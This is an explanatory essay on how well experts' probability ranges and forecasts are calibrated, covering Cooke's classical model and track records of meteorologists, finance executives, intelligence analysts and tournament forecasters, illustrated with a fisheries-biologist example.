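Alpert and Raiffa (2013) describe an early test in *A progress report on the training of probability assessors*, which the two Harvard researchers first wrote in 1969. For each unknown quantity, a person named a lower quartile, with a 25 percent chance that the truth was below it, and an upper quartile, with a 25 percent chance that the truth was above it. *Overconfidence in Estimation* (1991) calls the pair a "50%-confidence interval", but this report calls it a credible interval.

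Half of the true values should have fallen between the quartiles people gave, but twice as many fell outside as inside, according to a passage quoted in *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges* (2025). Coverage was therefore about 33 percent. Alpert and Raiffa thought that telling everyone to spread their quartiles further apart would not be enough, because results varied so much between questions and between people.

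Later experiments found much the same with wider ranges. McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv report in *Overconfidence in interval estimates* that people's 90 percent ranges typically contain the true value about half the time. If errors follow a bell curve, such ranges are about 41 percent as wide as they should be.

Overconfidence isn't universal, though. *Calibration of probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 2013) reviews the research up to 1980. Its abstract, reposted by Daily Speculations (2023), describes weather forecasters, who usually have several years of practice with probabilities, as quite well calibrated on events that either happen or don't.

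The wording of the question also changes the result. A researcher can ask for one range that is 80 percent sure to contain the truth, or for two separate numbers, one 90 percent sure to be too low and the other 90 percent sure to be too high. Both requests leave 10 percent outside each end, so they should produce the same range, but Soll and Klayman (2004) found that they don't. According to a post co-written by the philosopher Matthew Mandelkern, the range contained the truth 39 percent of the time when people gave a single range and 57 percent when they gave two bounds. *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (2020) reports Soll and Klayman's suggestion that producing two separate estimates makes people consider more evidence.

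Other question formats help too. Overcoming Bias' *How To Survey Confidence* quotes a study in which experts gave a realistic lower limit, a realistic upper limit and a best guess before rating their confidence in the range. Their 80 percent ranges contained the truth 68.1 percent of the time. In a dissertation at Carnegie Mellon University, Haran tested a method in which people spread 100 percent of their belief over intervals covering all possible values. Ranges built from their answers contained the truth significantly more often than 90 percent ranges that people stated directly.

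| Confidence in the range | How researchers asked for it | Ranges that contained the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Two quartiles (Alpert and Raiffa) | about 33% |
| 80% | One range (Soll and Klayman) | 39% |
| 80% | Two separate bounds (Soll and Klayman) | 57% |
| 80% | Limits, best guess, then confidence; experts only (Overcoming Bias) | 68.1% |
| 90% | Typical result (McKenzie and colleagues) | about 50% |

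Most of these studies put different questions to different people, so the rows don't rank the methods precisely. They do show that a reader judging "70 to 90 percent" should find out how the expert was asked for it. Soll and Klayman found that ranges were sometimes only 40 percent as wide as they needed to be to justify the stated confidence. If the biologist's 20-point range were that much too narrow, it would need to be 50 points wide, for instance from 45 to 95 percent.

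### Why people make ranges too narrow

One explanation is anchoring, in which a person starts from a best guess, moves outward to find each end of the range, and stops too soon. This would explain why it helps to ask for the limits before the best guess.

Another explanation is that people can recall only a few comparable cases. Suppose someone recalls n cases and gives the smallest and largest as her range. If the true value is like one more draw from the same population, it is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 values, so the chance that it falls inside her range is (n − 1)/(n + 1). With three cases the chance is 50 percent, and she would need nineteen to reach 90 percent. If someone else supplies the range, she can instead report what share of the cases she recalls fall inside it, and that share will be imprecise but not systematically too high.

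A third possibility is that people prefer to give informative answers. If a traveller asks when the ferry leaves, "between 8 a.m. and midnight" is almost certainly true but of little use. People in experiments may likewise give ranges narrow enough to be useful.

Random variation in width also lowers coverage, even if people choose the right width on average. Suppose a person's 90 percent ranges are half the correct width on half of the questions and one and a half times the correct width on the rest. If the errors follow a bell curve, coverage is 59 percent for the narrow ranges and 99 percent for the wide ones, or 79 percent overall. Soll and Klayman found that such variation can produce overconfidence, but that the main cause was a systematic tendency to make ranges too narrow.

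Experiments in which people judge existing ranges help to separate the explanations. *Subjective Probability Intervals* (2004) reports that overconfidence almost disappeared when participants estimated the chance that a given range contained the truth, instead of producing a range themselves. *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates* describes an experiment by Teigen and Jørgensen in which people produced 90 percent ranges and then gave those same ranges a much lower chance, such as 50 percent, of containing the answer. This result fits the preference for informative answers especially well, because the participants seem to have known that their ranges were too narrow. It could also be explained by participants recalling a new sample of cases when they judged their ranges.

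Knowing more about a subject doesn't seem to reduce overconfidence. McKenzie and colleagues asked information technology professionals and students at the University of California, San Diego, about both the technology industry and the university, so each group was expert on one topic and novice on the other. Experts' ranges were centred closer to the truth, which raised coverage, but were also narrower, which lowered it. These effects cancelled out, leaving experts about as overconfident as novices. The small-sample explanation predicts this result, because an expert knows more relevant cases, and these lie closer together, but coverage depends only on how many she recalls.

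### Are quiz questions a fair test?

Some of this overconfidence may come from the choice of questions, because quiz writers like surprising facts. Rome is slightly farther north than New York, but most people guess the opposite because New York has colder winters. Judging latitude by winter cold works for most pairs of cities, so a person who relies on it could be well calibrated on pairs drawn at random yet look overconfident on a quiz full of exceptions.

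The objection is good but can't explain all the results. Difficult questions should make people less accurate whether they give one range or two bounds, so difficulty doesn't account for the gap between 39 and 57 percent. Soll and Klayman also found much less overconfidence when people chose between two possible answers than when they gave ranges. They found substantial differences between subject areas as well. A fairer test of experts would use questions from their own field, ideally ones that resemble the judgement they were hired to make.

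### Cooke's classical model

Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for drawing probabilities or ranges from experts and recording their reasons. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology and the research institute Resources for the Future, developed a version in the 1980s that includes such a test. He calls it the classical model. *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination* gives the formulas. The procedure works as follows:

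1. The analyst collects test questions from the experts' field. The experts don't know the answers, but the analyst does or soon will.
2. For each test question and each real question, every expert gives a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile. These are values that the expert thinks have a 5, 50 and 95 percent chance of being above the truth. They divide the scale into four bins, which should contain the truth 5, 45, 45 and 5 percent of the time.
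3. The analyst counts how many true answers fell into each bin and computes a calibration score. This is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get counts at least as far from the expected shares by chance. Cooke's recent papers call it "statistical accuracy".
4. The analyst computes an information score, which is higher when the expert's belief is more concentrated. It doesn't depend on the true answers.
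5. The product of the two scores determines the expert's weight. An expert whose calibration score is below a cut-off gets no weight at all.
6. The analyst uses these weights to average the experts' probability distributions for the real questions.

The calibration score is calculated from 2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ), where N is the number of questions, sᵢ is the share of true answers in bin i and pᵢ is the expected share. A bin with no answers adds zero. If the expert is calibrated and the questions are independent, this quantity approximately follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. The score is the probability, under that distribution, of a value at least as large as the one calculated.

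The information score compares the expert's distribution with a flat one over a background range. If bin i covers a share wᵢ of that range, the score for one question is Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/wᵢ), and the analyst averages it over the questions. The background range normally runs from the lowest to the highest value that any expert named, widened to include the true answer if it is known, and then extended by 10 percent at each end. Doubling the information score corresponds roughly to halving the width of the 90 percent range.

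### Two experts and ten questions

Suppose a cautious biologist and a bold colleague each answer ten questions about last year's fish catches. For simplicity, every question has a background range of 0 to 100, and each expert gives the same percentiles every time. The cautious biologist gives 30, 50 and 70, and her colleague gives 40, 50 and 60. Of the ten true values, one lies below 30, two between 30 and 40, two between 40 and 50, three between 50 and 60, and two between 60 and 70.

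| | Cautious biologist | Bold colleague |
|---|---|---|
| 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles | 30, 50, 70 | 40, 50, 60 |
| True answers in the four bins | 1, 4, 5, 0 | 3, 2, 3, 2 |
| Chi-square quantity | 1.50 | 10.62 |
| Calibration score | 0.68 | 0.014 |
| Information score | 0.55 | 1.15 |
| Product | 0.376 | 0.016 |
| Weight, with no cut-off | 96% | 4% |

For the cautious biologist, the information score is 0.1 × ln(0.05/0.30) + 0.9 × ln(0.45/0.20) = 0.55. Her colleague's ranges are half as wide, so his score is about twice hers, at 1.15. But five answers fell outside his ranges and only one fell outside hers, so her calibration score is 49 times his. Calibration scores vary far more than information scores, so they largely determine the weights.

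The analyst chooses the cut-off that gives the combined distribution the highest product of calibration and information scores on the test questions. The choice hardly matters in this example, because the combined 90 percent range runs from 30.02 to 69.98 with weights of 96 and 4 percent, and from 30 to 70 if the colleague gets no weight.

An expert can't get a perfect calibration score by giving enormous ranges. If all ten answers fell inside the 90 percent ranges, five on each side of the medians, the score would be 0.55, below the cautious biologist's 0.68. But ten questions are a weak test. If four answers fell outside the ranges, two below and two above, and the other six split evenly around the medians, the score would be 0.10. By the usual 5 percent standard, that isn't low enough to reject the claim that the expert is calibrated.

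Cooke grades the answers as a set because he objects to adding up separate scores for each question, as the Brier score does. Suppose an expert gives a 50 percent chance of heads for every toss of an unfamiliar coin. Her Brier score is 0.25 on each toss, so her total is the same after 100 heads as after 50 heads and 50 tails. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, treat this as a reason to reject the approach. The total does have this limit, but a second expert who had noticed the coin's bias would still get a better Brier score.

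### How 530 experts did

In *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) collected 49 studies from 2006 onward, with 530 experts and 580 test questions on subjects such as volcanoes, melting ice sheets, airport safety and antibiotic resistance. Only 140 of the experts, or 26 percent, had calibration scores high enough to pass at the 5 percent level. This is a poor result, because a test of about 12 questions, the average per study, would pass even an expert whose 90 percent ranges missed four answers in ten. The result also weakens the objection about trivia, because the questions came from the experts' own fields. However, analysts still chose the questions and could have chosen unusually hard ones.

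Most panels had at least one or two experts who passed. In the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke examined, the best expert's calibration score was typically 890,000 times the worst expert's. That ratio exaggerates the difference in skill, because a few extra misses can lower the score enormously.

Some of the differences between experts might have been luck. An expert could have been tired that day, or the questions might have happened to suit her. To test this, Cooke and colleagues took the experts' answers to each question and assigned them at random to imaginary experts, repeating this 1,000 times per study. If the differences were only noise, the real panel's average calibration score should have been above the 95th percentile of the shuffled averages in two or three of the 49 studies. It was above that level in 20. The researchers estimate that noise alone could still explain the differences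 in about a fifth of the panels.

### Do performance weights improve the result?

If some experts consistently give better ranges on test questions, it makes sense to give them more weight. The alternative is to weight all experts equally, which needs no test questions. Performance weights scored higher than equal weights on the product of calibration and information in 32 of Colson and Cooke's 33 studies. But this comparison used the same questions to choose the weights and to grade the result, which favoured performance weights.

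Robert Clemen raised this criticism in 2008. He proposed leaving out one test question at a time, computing the experts' weights from the remaining questions, and checking how well the weighted combination predicted the omitted answer. Performance weights beat equal weights in nine of 14 studies. If the two methods were equally good, performance weights would win at least nine times about 21 percent of the time, so the result is only weak evidence that they predict better.

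Cooke replied that leaving out one question unfairly penalises performance weights. If an expert did badly on a question, removing it raises her weight when the analyst tests the forecast on that question. Colson and Cooke repeat his example of two experts who give a coin an 80 percent and a 20 percent chance of heads. After equal numbers of heads and tails, their records earn them equal weights, and the combined forecast is 50 percent. If one tail is removed, the first expert gets four times the second's weight, and the combined forecast gives that tail a 32 percent chance. When each of ten tosses is left out in turn, the combined forecasts give the observed results about 1 percent of the probability that 50 percent forecasts would.

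The example proves that the bias exists, but it doesn't show how much the bias affected Clemen's 14 studies, because the two experts are equally wrong in opposite directions and equal weights happen to be ideal for them. *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* (Cooke, 2013) describes other researchers' attempts to settle the matter with Cooke's database. In 2008, Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage for performance weights in 28 studies, but a year later they found no significant difference in 40 studies. Colson and Cooke point out large discrepancies between Lin and Cheng's values and those from the standard software.

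In their test, Colson and Cooke set the weights with 80 percent of the questions and score the combination on the rest. With ten questions, there are 45 ways to choose the eight, and they average the results over all 45. Performance weights won in 26 of 33 studies, and in 42 of 49 when Cooke and colleagues later extended the test. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of results this lopsided would be about one in a thousand for the first test and one in five million for the second.

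Performance weights did better than equal weights because they gave narrower ranges, not because they were better calibrated. On questions not used to set the weights, the average calibration score in the 49 studies was 0.43 for performance weights and 0.54 for equal weights. Both are respectable, since a perfectly calibrated forecaster would average 0.5. In Colson and Cooke's data, performance weights had about twice the information score of equal weights, which corresponds to ranges about half as wide. The choice between them therefore depends on how much a user values narrow ranges. An engineer who is setting the height of a sea wall and mainly fears a flood above the top of the range could reasonably choose equal weights.

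The test also scores performance weights by the product they are designed to maximise. They also do better on a separate criterion that Clemen had proposed, the distance between the combination's median and the truth. In Eggstaff and colleagues' analysis of older studies, the performance-weighted median was closer to the truth in 74 percent of 75 million comparisons. The comparisons reuse the same few dozen studies, so they are not independent.

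A weighting method with a good average record can still give experts unstable weights in a particular study. In a 2018 study of ice sheets, 20 experts answered 16 test questions. Cooke and colleagues recomputed the weights with each of the 560 possible sets of 13 questions. Eight experts received some weight in at least one set, and for seven of them the weight ranged from zero to 100 percent. They conclude that such tests support the weighting method but not any specific set of weights.

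### Averaging distributions or averaging percentiles

Whatever the weights, an analyst still has to decide how to merge the ranges. Cooke and colleagues compare two methods using an example in which one expert's 90 percent range runs from 0 to 1 and another's from 10 to 11. If the analyst averages the percentiles, the combined range runs from 5 to 6, which is as narrow as each original range, but neither expert thinks it likely to contain the true value. If she averages the probability distributions, which statisticians call pooling, the range runs from about 0 to 11, with most of the probability near the two ends and no more than 5 percent between 1 and 10.

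The difference in width follows from the arithmetic. Averaging percentiles gives a range whose width is the average of the experts' widths, however far apart their ranges are. Pooling the distributions adds width when the experts disagree, because the pooled variance is the average of the experts' variances plus the variance of their means. Colson and Cooke reproduce a proof by Bamber and colleagues that, for two experts with densities f and g, averaging percentiles gives a density of 2/(1/f + 1/g), with each density taken at that expert's own value for the percentile. This is the harmonic mean of the two densities, which stays close to the smaller one. The harmonic mean of 0.01 and 0.99 is about 0.02, while their ordinary average is 0.5.

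The biologist's range could result from how the estimates were combined. Suppose one colleague is 90 percent sure that between 60 and 82 percent of stocks fished this hard will collapse, with a median of 71. Another is 90 percent sure that between 80 and 98 percent will, with a median of 89. Averaging their percentiles gives 70 to 90 percent. Pooling their distributions gives roughly 61 to 97 percent, which is 36 points wide instead of 20. If a report gives only the experts' estimate of "70 to 90 percent" loss, a reader can't tell whether they agreed or whether averaging hid their disagreement.

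In 18 of the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke discuss, averaged percentiles failed the calibration test at the 5 percent level, and in nine of those they also failed at the 0.1 percent level. Lichtendahl and colleagues recommended averaging percentiles in 2013, and it is easier than pooling because the analyst doesn't need full distributions. Pooling can also make ranges too wide if each expert is already well calibrated, but most of Cooke's experts are overconfident, so the added width helps to correct their errors.

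Pooling also improved single-number forecasts. In a study for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016. The answer was 200. Cooke and colleagues report that the average of the experts' medians was 533, but the median of the experts' pooled distribution was close to 200. Over 570 such forecasts, the typical error from averaging medians was 1.46 times the error from equal-weight pooling and 1.65 times the error from performance-weighted pooling. The second ratio means that errors fell by about 39 percent, not the 65 percent that Cooke and colleagues state.

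### From test questions to an unprecedented event

In *Expert Elicitation*, Colson and Cooke (2018) acknowledge that expert judgements are hard to validate because people turn to them when other data don't exist. Splitting the test questions into two groups doesn't remove this difficulty, because both groups come from the same set. The shuffling experiment shows that some experts really are better at answering test questions, but not that the same experts would be better at judging something that has never happened.

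The tests also use a different kind of question. In the classical model, experts give percentiles for quantities, such as the number of contaminated samples. An event that either happens or doesn't has no 5th or 95th percentile, so an expert can give only a probability for it. Soll and Klayman's results suggest that skill at one task may not carry over to the other, since people were much less overconfident when they chose between two answers than when they gave ranges. People may also reason differently about the two tasks, since Soll, Palley and colleagues, in *Overconfidence in probability distributions*, discuss evidence that people reason differently when they think of something as one case from a class than when they think of it as a unique event.

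Choosing test questions raises the reference class problem again. The biologist might be tested on last year's catches, on the recovery of stocks after past fishing bans, or on collapses in other seas. The second and third sets are closer to her real question, but there may be few such cases, and she may already know how they turned out. Her score doesn't measure how similar the test cases are to her own stock, so how far it applies to that stock's future is a matter of judgement.

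If an expert's 90 percent ranges miss half the answers in a test on fish stocks with decades of records, a reader has good reason to widen her range for a stock in conditions nobody has observed. If she does well, she has shown that she can judge the limits of her knowledge where records exist, but her score is not evidence of how cod will respond to water warmer than any in those records.

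## Track records of forecasters whose predictions came due

Some experts can be graded on their own forecasts instead of test questions, because the outcomes are soon known. A meteorologist who gives a 30 percent chance of rain knows by the next evening whether it rained, and makes thousands of such forecasts within a few years. Researchers have graded forecasts by meteorologists, finance executives, political experts and intelligence analysts. Some of these groups gave probabilities close to how often the events happened, while others were far off.

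### Weather offices

The US National Weather Service has given the public probabilities of rain since 1965. *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (Murphy and Winkler, 1977) concluded from the service's routine forecasts and from experiments that forecasters can state reliable (meteorologists' term for well-calibrated) probabilities for rain and temperature.

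Murphy and Winkler had already tested ranges in experiments described in *The Use of Credible Intervals in Temperature Forecasting* (1975). Nine forecasters in Denver and Milwaukee predicted high and low temperatures 12 to 36 hours ahead while on ordinary duty. Five stated ranges at fixed levels of confidence. Each named a median, split the temperatures on either side of it into two equally likely parts to get a 50 percent range, and then split the outer parts again to get a 75 percent range. The other four named a median and then judged how likely the temperature was to fall within ranges 5°F and 9°F wide around it.

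| Range | Denver: stated | Denver: observed | Milwaukee: stated | Milwaukee: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent range | 50% | 45.5% | 50% | 53.9% |
| 75 percent range | 75% | 73.5% | 75% | 79.4% |
| 5°F wide | 60% (average) | 46% | 47% (average) | 40% |
| 9°F wide | 80% (average) | 66% | 72% (average) | 66% |

The first two rows show close to perfect coverage. With 132 forecasts in Denver, chance alone could easily produce a gap of 4.5 points. The forecasters achieved this coverage with narrow ranges, less than half as wide as those Murphy and Winkler calculated from the previous five years of temperatures for the same month.

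The last two rows show overconfidence of 6 to 14 points. This is the opposite of the laboratory finding that people do better when judging an existing range than when producing one. Only two forecasters in each city worked with fixed widths, so the difference may be due more to those four people than to the method.

It is unclear whether practice explains the forecasters' good results. They had worked with probabilities for more than five years on average, but the one who seemed to do best had only a year and a half of experience, the least of the nine. Murphy and Winkler also found no clear improvement from the first half of each person's forecasts to the second.

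### Finance departments

Chief financial officers did far worse at a task that looks similar. *Managerial Miscalibration* (Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, 2013) used 40 quarterly surveys of US finance executives from June 2001 to March 2011. The executives predicted the next year's return on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies' shares. They also gave a low figure that the actual return had a one-in-ten chance of falling below, and a high figure that it had a one-in-ten chance of exceeding. The two figures form an 80 percent range, but only 36.3 percent of the 13,346 ranges contained the actual return. Even in the calmest quarters, the figure was 59 percent.

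The ranges were much too narrow. On average they were 14.5 percentage points wide, while the middle 80 percent of actual one-year returns spanned 42.2 points. Only 3.4 percent of the executives gave a range wider than that. If returns follow a bell curve, a perfectly centred range of 14.5 points would contain about 34 percent of them, which is close to what happened. The question's format doesn't explain the low coverage, because it asked for the two bounds separately, which had raised coverage in Soll and Klayman's experiments.

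The number of forecasts makes this evidence look stronger than it is. Everyone who answered in the same quarter was predicting the same return, and the one-year periods overlap, so the 13,346 ranges cover only about ten separate years, one of which included the 2008 crash. Only 5 to 8 percent of the people surveyed replied, and they may have been unusual. But the comparison of widths doesn't depend on one bad year, and Ben-David and colleagues cite a study by Inoue, Kato and Yamasaki that found similar overconfidence among Japanese chief executives in 50 years of survey data.

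In turbulent markets, the executives lowered the bottom of their ranges, but not by nearly enough, and outcomes fell inside the ranges least often at those times. Their ranges were also too narrow for the returns on their own companies' projects, which they presumably knew much more about.

### Political experts and intelligence analysts

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, published the best-known study of political experts in 2005. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) reports that the experts beat undergraduates but did much worse than the better statistical models. They were overconfident, and experience didn't help. The most accurate were those Tetlock called foxes, who drew on many ideas instead of fitting everything into one framework.

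Mandel and Barnes then studied forecasts by 15 analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa for the Canadian government's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat. Between 2005 and 2011, the analysts had given probabilities for their forecasts in internal drafts, on a nine-point scale from 0/10 to 10/10. Two outside experts checked the outcomes, and 1,514 forecasts could be scored.

Their average Brier score was 0.074. The score can be split into three parts, which separate a forecaster's calibration from her ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones:

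Brier score = uncertainty − discrimination + miscalibration

Uncertainty is b(1 − b), where b is the base rate of the events, and it equals the score of a forecaster who states the base rate every time. Discrimination measures how far the share of events that happened at each stated probability is from the base rate. Miscalibration is the average squared gap between the stated probability and that share. A forecaster who says "30 percent" every morning in a town where it rains on 30 percent of days scores 0.21 − 0 + 0 = 0.21. The Canadian analysts scored 0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016 = 0.074.

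Discrimination removed 76 percent of the uncertainty, compared with about 20 percent for the best forecasters in Tetlock's study. The square root of 0.016 gives a typical gap of 12.7 percentage points between stated probability and observed frequency. Mandel and Barnes say this gap is 25 percent smaller than in Tetlock's study, so the gap for his experts was about 17 points.

The Canadian analysts also erred in the opposite direction, by being underconfident. When Mandel and Barnes retrospectively made the forecasts more extreme, for instance by moving 75 percent to 90 and 90 percent to 100, the typical gap shrank to 4.6 points. A reader of the laboratory studies who widened these analysts' estimates by habit, or pulled them towards 50 percent, would have made them worse. Mandel and Barnes warn other agencies not to copy their correction without first studying their own forecasts.

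The analysts chose what to forecast, which could have raised their scores. One published example gives a 10 percent chance that either of two countries will decide to launch an offensive war in the next six months, and an analyst can often be right by predicting that little will change. A follow-up study, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, examined 3,622 forecasts and was able to score 2,013 of them. These were again well calibrated but underconfident. The study found no evidence that easy topics explained the good results, and the forecasts that analysts had marked as key judgments were as accurate as the rest. However, Tetlock's experts and the Canadians answered different questions, so the difference between 20 and 76 percent can't be attributed to skill alone.

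Forecasters in a tournament don't choose how the questions are worded. From 2011 to 2015 the US government's Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity wrote questions with fixed deadlines, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a given date. The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock helped to lead, recruited volunteers to answer them. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017) analysed 888,328 of the forecasts, made by 1,832 people on 380 questions.

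These volunteers averaged a Brier score of 0.153, compared with 0.25 for answering 50 percent every time. Their confidence exceeded their accuracy by about 3 percentage points, and by about 1 point among those who had training and worked in teams. People who worked alone without training scored 0.189, and trained teams scored 0.136. The top 2 percent each year, whom the project named "superforecasters", scored 0.093.

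The superforecasters generally stayed ahead in later years, which suggests that more than luck had put them in the top 2 percent. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, which covers the first two years and 743 participants, also found that individual skill was surprisingly consistent. Some of this skill can be taught. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports that less than an hour of training improved Brier scores by 6 to 11 percent compared with a control group.

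### What a precise number is worth

Friedman and colleagues also used the tournament to test whether "80 percent" gives a reader more information than a coarse band such as "probably". They sorted the forecasts into bands, replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its band, and recalculated the Brier scores. With two bands, every forecast above 50 percent becomes 75 percent. Two bands correspond roughly to the use of only "we judge" in intelligence reports, and three to low, moderate and high confidence. The table shows how much worse the scores became, averaged over questions, with the median in brackets.

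| Number of equal bands | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Seven | 1.9% (1.2%) | 40.4% (10.2%) |
| Three | 11.8% (7.3%) | 236.1% (54.7%) |
| Two | 31.4% (22.1%) | 562.0% (141.7%) |

The averages for superforecasters are enormous partly because some scores were close to zero before rounding. A forecaster who gives 98 percent to an event that happens scores 0.0004. Rounding her forecast to 75 percent raises the score about 156 times, to 0.0625, although most people would call both forecasts good. The medians are a better guide, and they still show a substantial loss of accuracy.

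Rounding also reduces the accuracy of forecasts that aren't near-certain. Among forecasts from 72 to 85 percent, the band closest to the middle of the biologist's range, rounding to the midpoint worsened the score by an average of 4.3 percent for all forecasters and 16.2 percent for superforecasters.

If the biologist were perfectly calibrated, rounding her probabilities would raise, and so worsen, her expected Brier score by the square of the rounding error. When the chance of collapse is p and she states m, her expected score is p(1 − m)² + (1 − p)m², which equals p(1 − p) + (p − m)². Suppose she forecasts many stocks, her exact probabilities are spread evenly from 70 to 90 percent, and she reports 80 each time. Her average score rises from 0.157 to 0.160, or about 2 percent. The increase is largest at the ends of the range. For stocks with a 90 percent chance of collapse, her score rises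 from 0.09 to 0.10, or 11 percent.

How fine a distinction is worth making depends on the forecaster. For each person, Friedman and colleagues looked for the smallest number of bands into which they could round the forecasts without a statistically detectable loss of accuracy. Superforecasters averaged 11.3 bands, each about 9 points wide, so the difference between their 80 and their 90 percent generally carried information. For an average participant who was not a superforecaster, their regression implies fewer than four bands, each more than 25 points wide. Part of that difference is statistical, because a loss is easier to detect in people who made more forecasts. But it suggests that a range of 70 to 90 percent would discard real information from the best forecasters and little detectable information from an ordinary one.

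Ordinary forecasters were also overconfident in their most extreme forecasts. Rounding forecasts below 14 percent or above 86 percent to the midpoint of each range slightly improved their median score.

This was a calculation, not an experiment in which some people forecast in words and others in numbers. Participants made their forecasts an average of 76 days before the question closed, and Friedman and colleagues state that the data can't show whether precision helps in forecasts that run for several years.

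### What the good records have in common

The usual explanation for good calibration is that forecasters answer many similar questions, learn the outcomes quickly, can't dispute them, and receive scores. The tournament met all four conditions, and weather forecasting meets at least the first three. But the other records show that these conditions don't guarantee good calibration, and that not all of them are necessary.

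Nobody can grade a forecast without a clear outcome. *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) points out that "might happen" can mean a probability anywhere from 10 to 90 percent, depending on context. An expert whose prediction fails can also say that the event almost happened or will happen later. Even the Canadian analysts, who wrote down probabilities, worded about a fifth of their numerical forecasts too loosely for the coders to tell whether the event had occurred.

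Clear outcomes aren't enough, though. Nobody can dispute the annual return on the S&P 500, and the finance executives still missed it nearly two times in three. They got less feedback than weather forecasters, because a one-year forecast produces one outcome a year, while a weather forecaster gets several a week. Forecasters can also draw the wrong lesson from a long run of outcomes. Deaves, Lüders and Schröder, in a study cited by Ben-David and colleagues, found that German stock market forecasters became more overconfident after their predictions succeeded.

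The Canadian analysts don't fit the usual explanation, because they were well calibrated without any systematic feedback on their accuracy. Mandel and Barnes think accountability may be the reason. The analysts had to defend each judgement to their managers and to sceptical readers in government, while Tetlock's experts knew that researchers would analyse their answers anonymously. That pressure would encourage caution, and the analysts were indeed most underconfident on difficult and important questions. With regular scores, they might have learned that they could be more confident.

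Good records also tend to come from people who can't affect the outcome, such as meteorologists. A doctor, by contrast, treats the patient whose recovery she has predicted, and Mandel and Barnes note that she is unlikely to question her forecast if the patient recovers. If the fisheries biologist gives a 70 to 90 percent chance of collapse at the present catch and the government responds by closing the fishery, her forecast can't be tested. Mandel and Barnes did not score any conditional forecasts, which made up 15 percent of the judgements in the Canadian reports.

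Of these possible causes, only training and teamwork have experimental support, because the Good Judgment Project randomly assigned forecasters to them. The evidence for the others comes from comparing a few professions that also differ in many other ways. Meteorologists, for instance, have physical models of the atmosphere, and their forecasts might be well calibrated mainly because tomorrow's weather is easier to predict than next year's share prices.

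### Whether the skill carries over to distant events

People disagree about how much weight to give a forecaster's excellent record on questions that closed within three months when she estimates the probability of an event in 2050.

Those who think a track record counts for a lot can argue that forecasting skill is general. The tournament's questions ranged from elections to economic growth to nuclear tests, and Friedman and colleagues found that a question's region and topic did little to predict how finely forecasters could distinguish probabilities. Superforecasters weren't necessarily experts on the subjects they forecast, but they shared a willingness to approach each problem flexibly and use many kinds of evidence. There's no obvious reason why that should stop being useful after a year.

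Forecasting skill also didn't fade noticeably over the periods researchers could test. The Canadian analysts distinguished events that happened from those that didn't about as well when the outcome was six months to a year away as when it was nearer, and they were just as underconfident. Friedman and colleagues likewise found that precise numbers remained useful for the tournament's longer-range questions.

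Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, observe that policy decisions already rest on beliefs about events such as Greece leaving the eurozone or Iran complying with the 2015 nuclear agreement. If governments must act on somebody's belief about a one-off event, it makes sense to prefer the belief of someone who has forecast other one-off events well.

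For the opposing view, Friedman and colleagues quote John Stuart Mill, who held in the nineteenth century that probability assessments "are of no real value" unless they come from large amounts of reliable data, and Keynes, who wrote in 1937 of some matters that "We simply do not know." The tournament is fair evidence against Mill's view, because volunteers without large data sets produced probabilities that matched outcomes well. It doesn't answer the narrower objection that nobody has a record on events decades away. Thirty years is about 144 times as long as 76 days, and the well-calibrated political and intelligence forecasts all came due within about a year.

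Even a slightly longer lead time may make forecasters' ranges too narrow. In Denver, the forecasters' 75 percent ranges contained the temperature 80.3 percent of the time at 12 hours ahead, but only 66.7 percent of the time at 24 hours. They widened their ranges only from 11.4°F to 11.9°F on average for the longer forecast. There were just 66 forecasts at each lead time, so the drop could be chance. If the drop is real, experienced forecasters underestimated how much harder their task became when the lead time doubled, even though they learned the actual temperature every day.

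To be calibrated at long range, a forecaster has to judge how much worse she will be at telling likely events from unlikely ones. On questions about next month, she may be right to give one event 95 percent and another 5 percent. On questions about thirty years from now, most of what she knows about the present may no longer matter. She should then move both estimates towards the base rate, but an event without precedent doesn't have one.

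The longest forecasts in any of these studies are the finance executives' predictions of average yearly returns over ten years. Ben-David and colleagues report that these were also overconfident, but less so than the one-year predictions. That gap could arise without any difference in skill, because good and bad years partly cancel, so ten-year averages vary less than single years do. If yearly returns are independent, the one-year spread of 42.2 points shrinks by a factor of √10, to about 13 points for a ten-year average. An executive who gave the same 14.5-point range for both would be severely overconfident about the one-year return and slightly underconfident about the ten-year average. Most of the ten-year forecasts also hadn't come due when the paper appeared in 2013, so the finding can't rest mainly on outcomes.

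A direct test is slow. The biologist would need about 61 independent forecasts to estimate how often her 80 percent forecasts come true to within 10 points. If she made them all at age 30, each with a deadline thirty years away, she would have the full results at 60.

A forecaster can partly test a long-range forecast early if it has short-term consequences. Suppose she gives each of twenty independent stocks an 80 percent chance of collapse within 25 years and thinks the yearly risk is constant. This implies that each stock has a 1 − 0.2^(5/25) = 27.5 percent chance of collapse within five years, so she should expect five or six collapses by then. If there are none, that is strong evidence against her forecast, which gives that result a probability of only 0.2⁴, or 0.16 percent.

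This test fails if she expects the danger to come late, for example once the water has warmed past some threshold, because she would then also predict twenty healthy stocks after five years. It also needs twenty stocks. For a single event that has never happened before, a quiet first five years would have a probability of 72.5 percent even if she were right about the constant risk, so it would be very weak evidence against her forecast.

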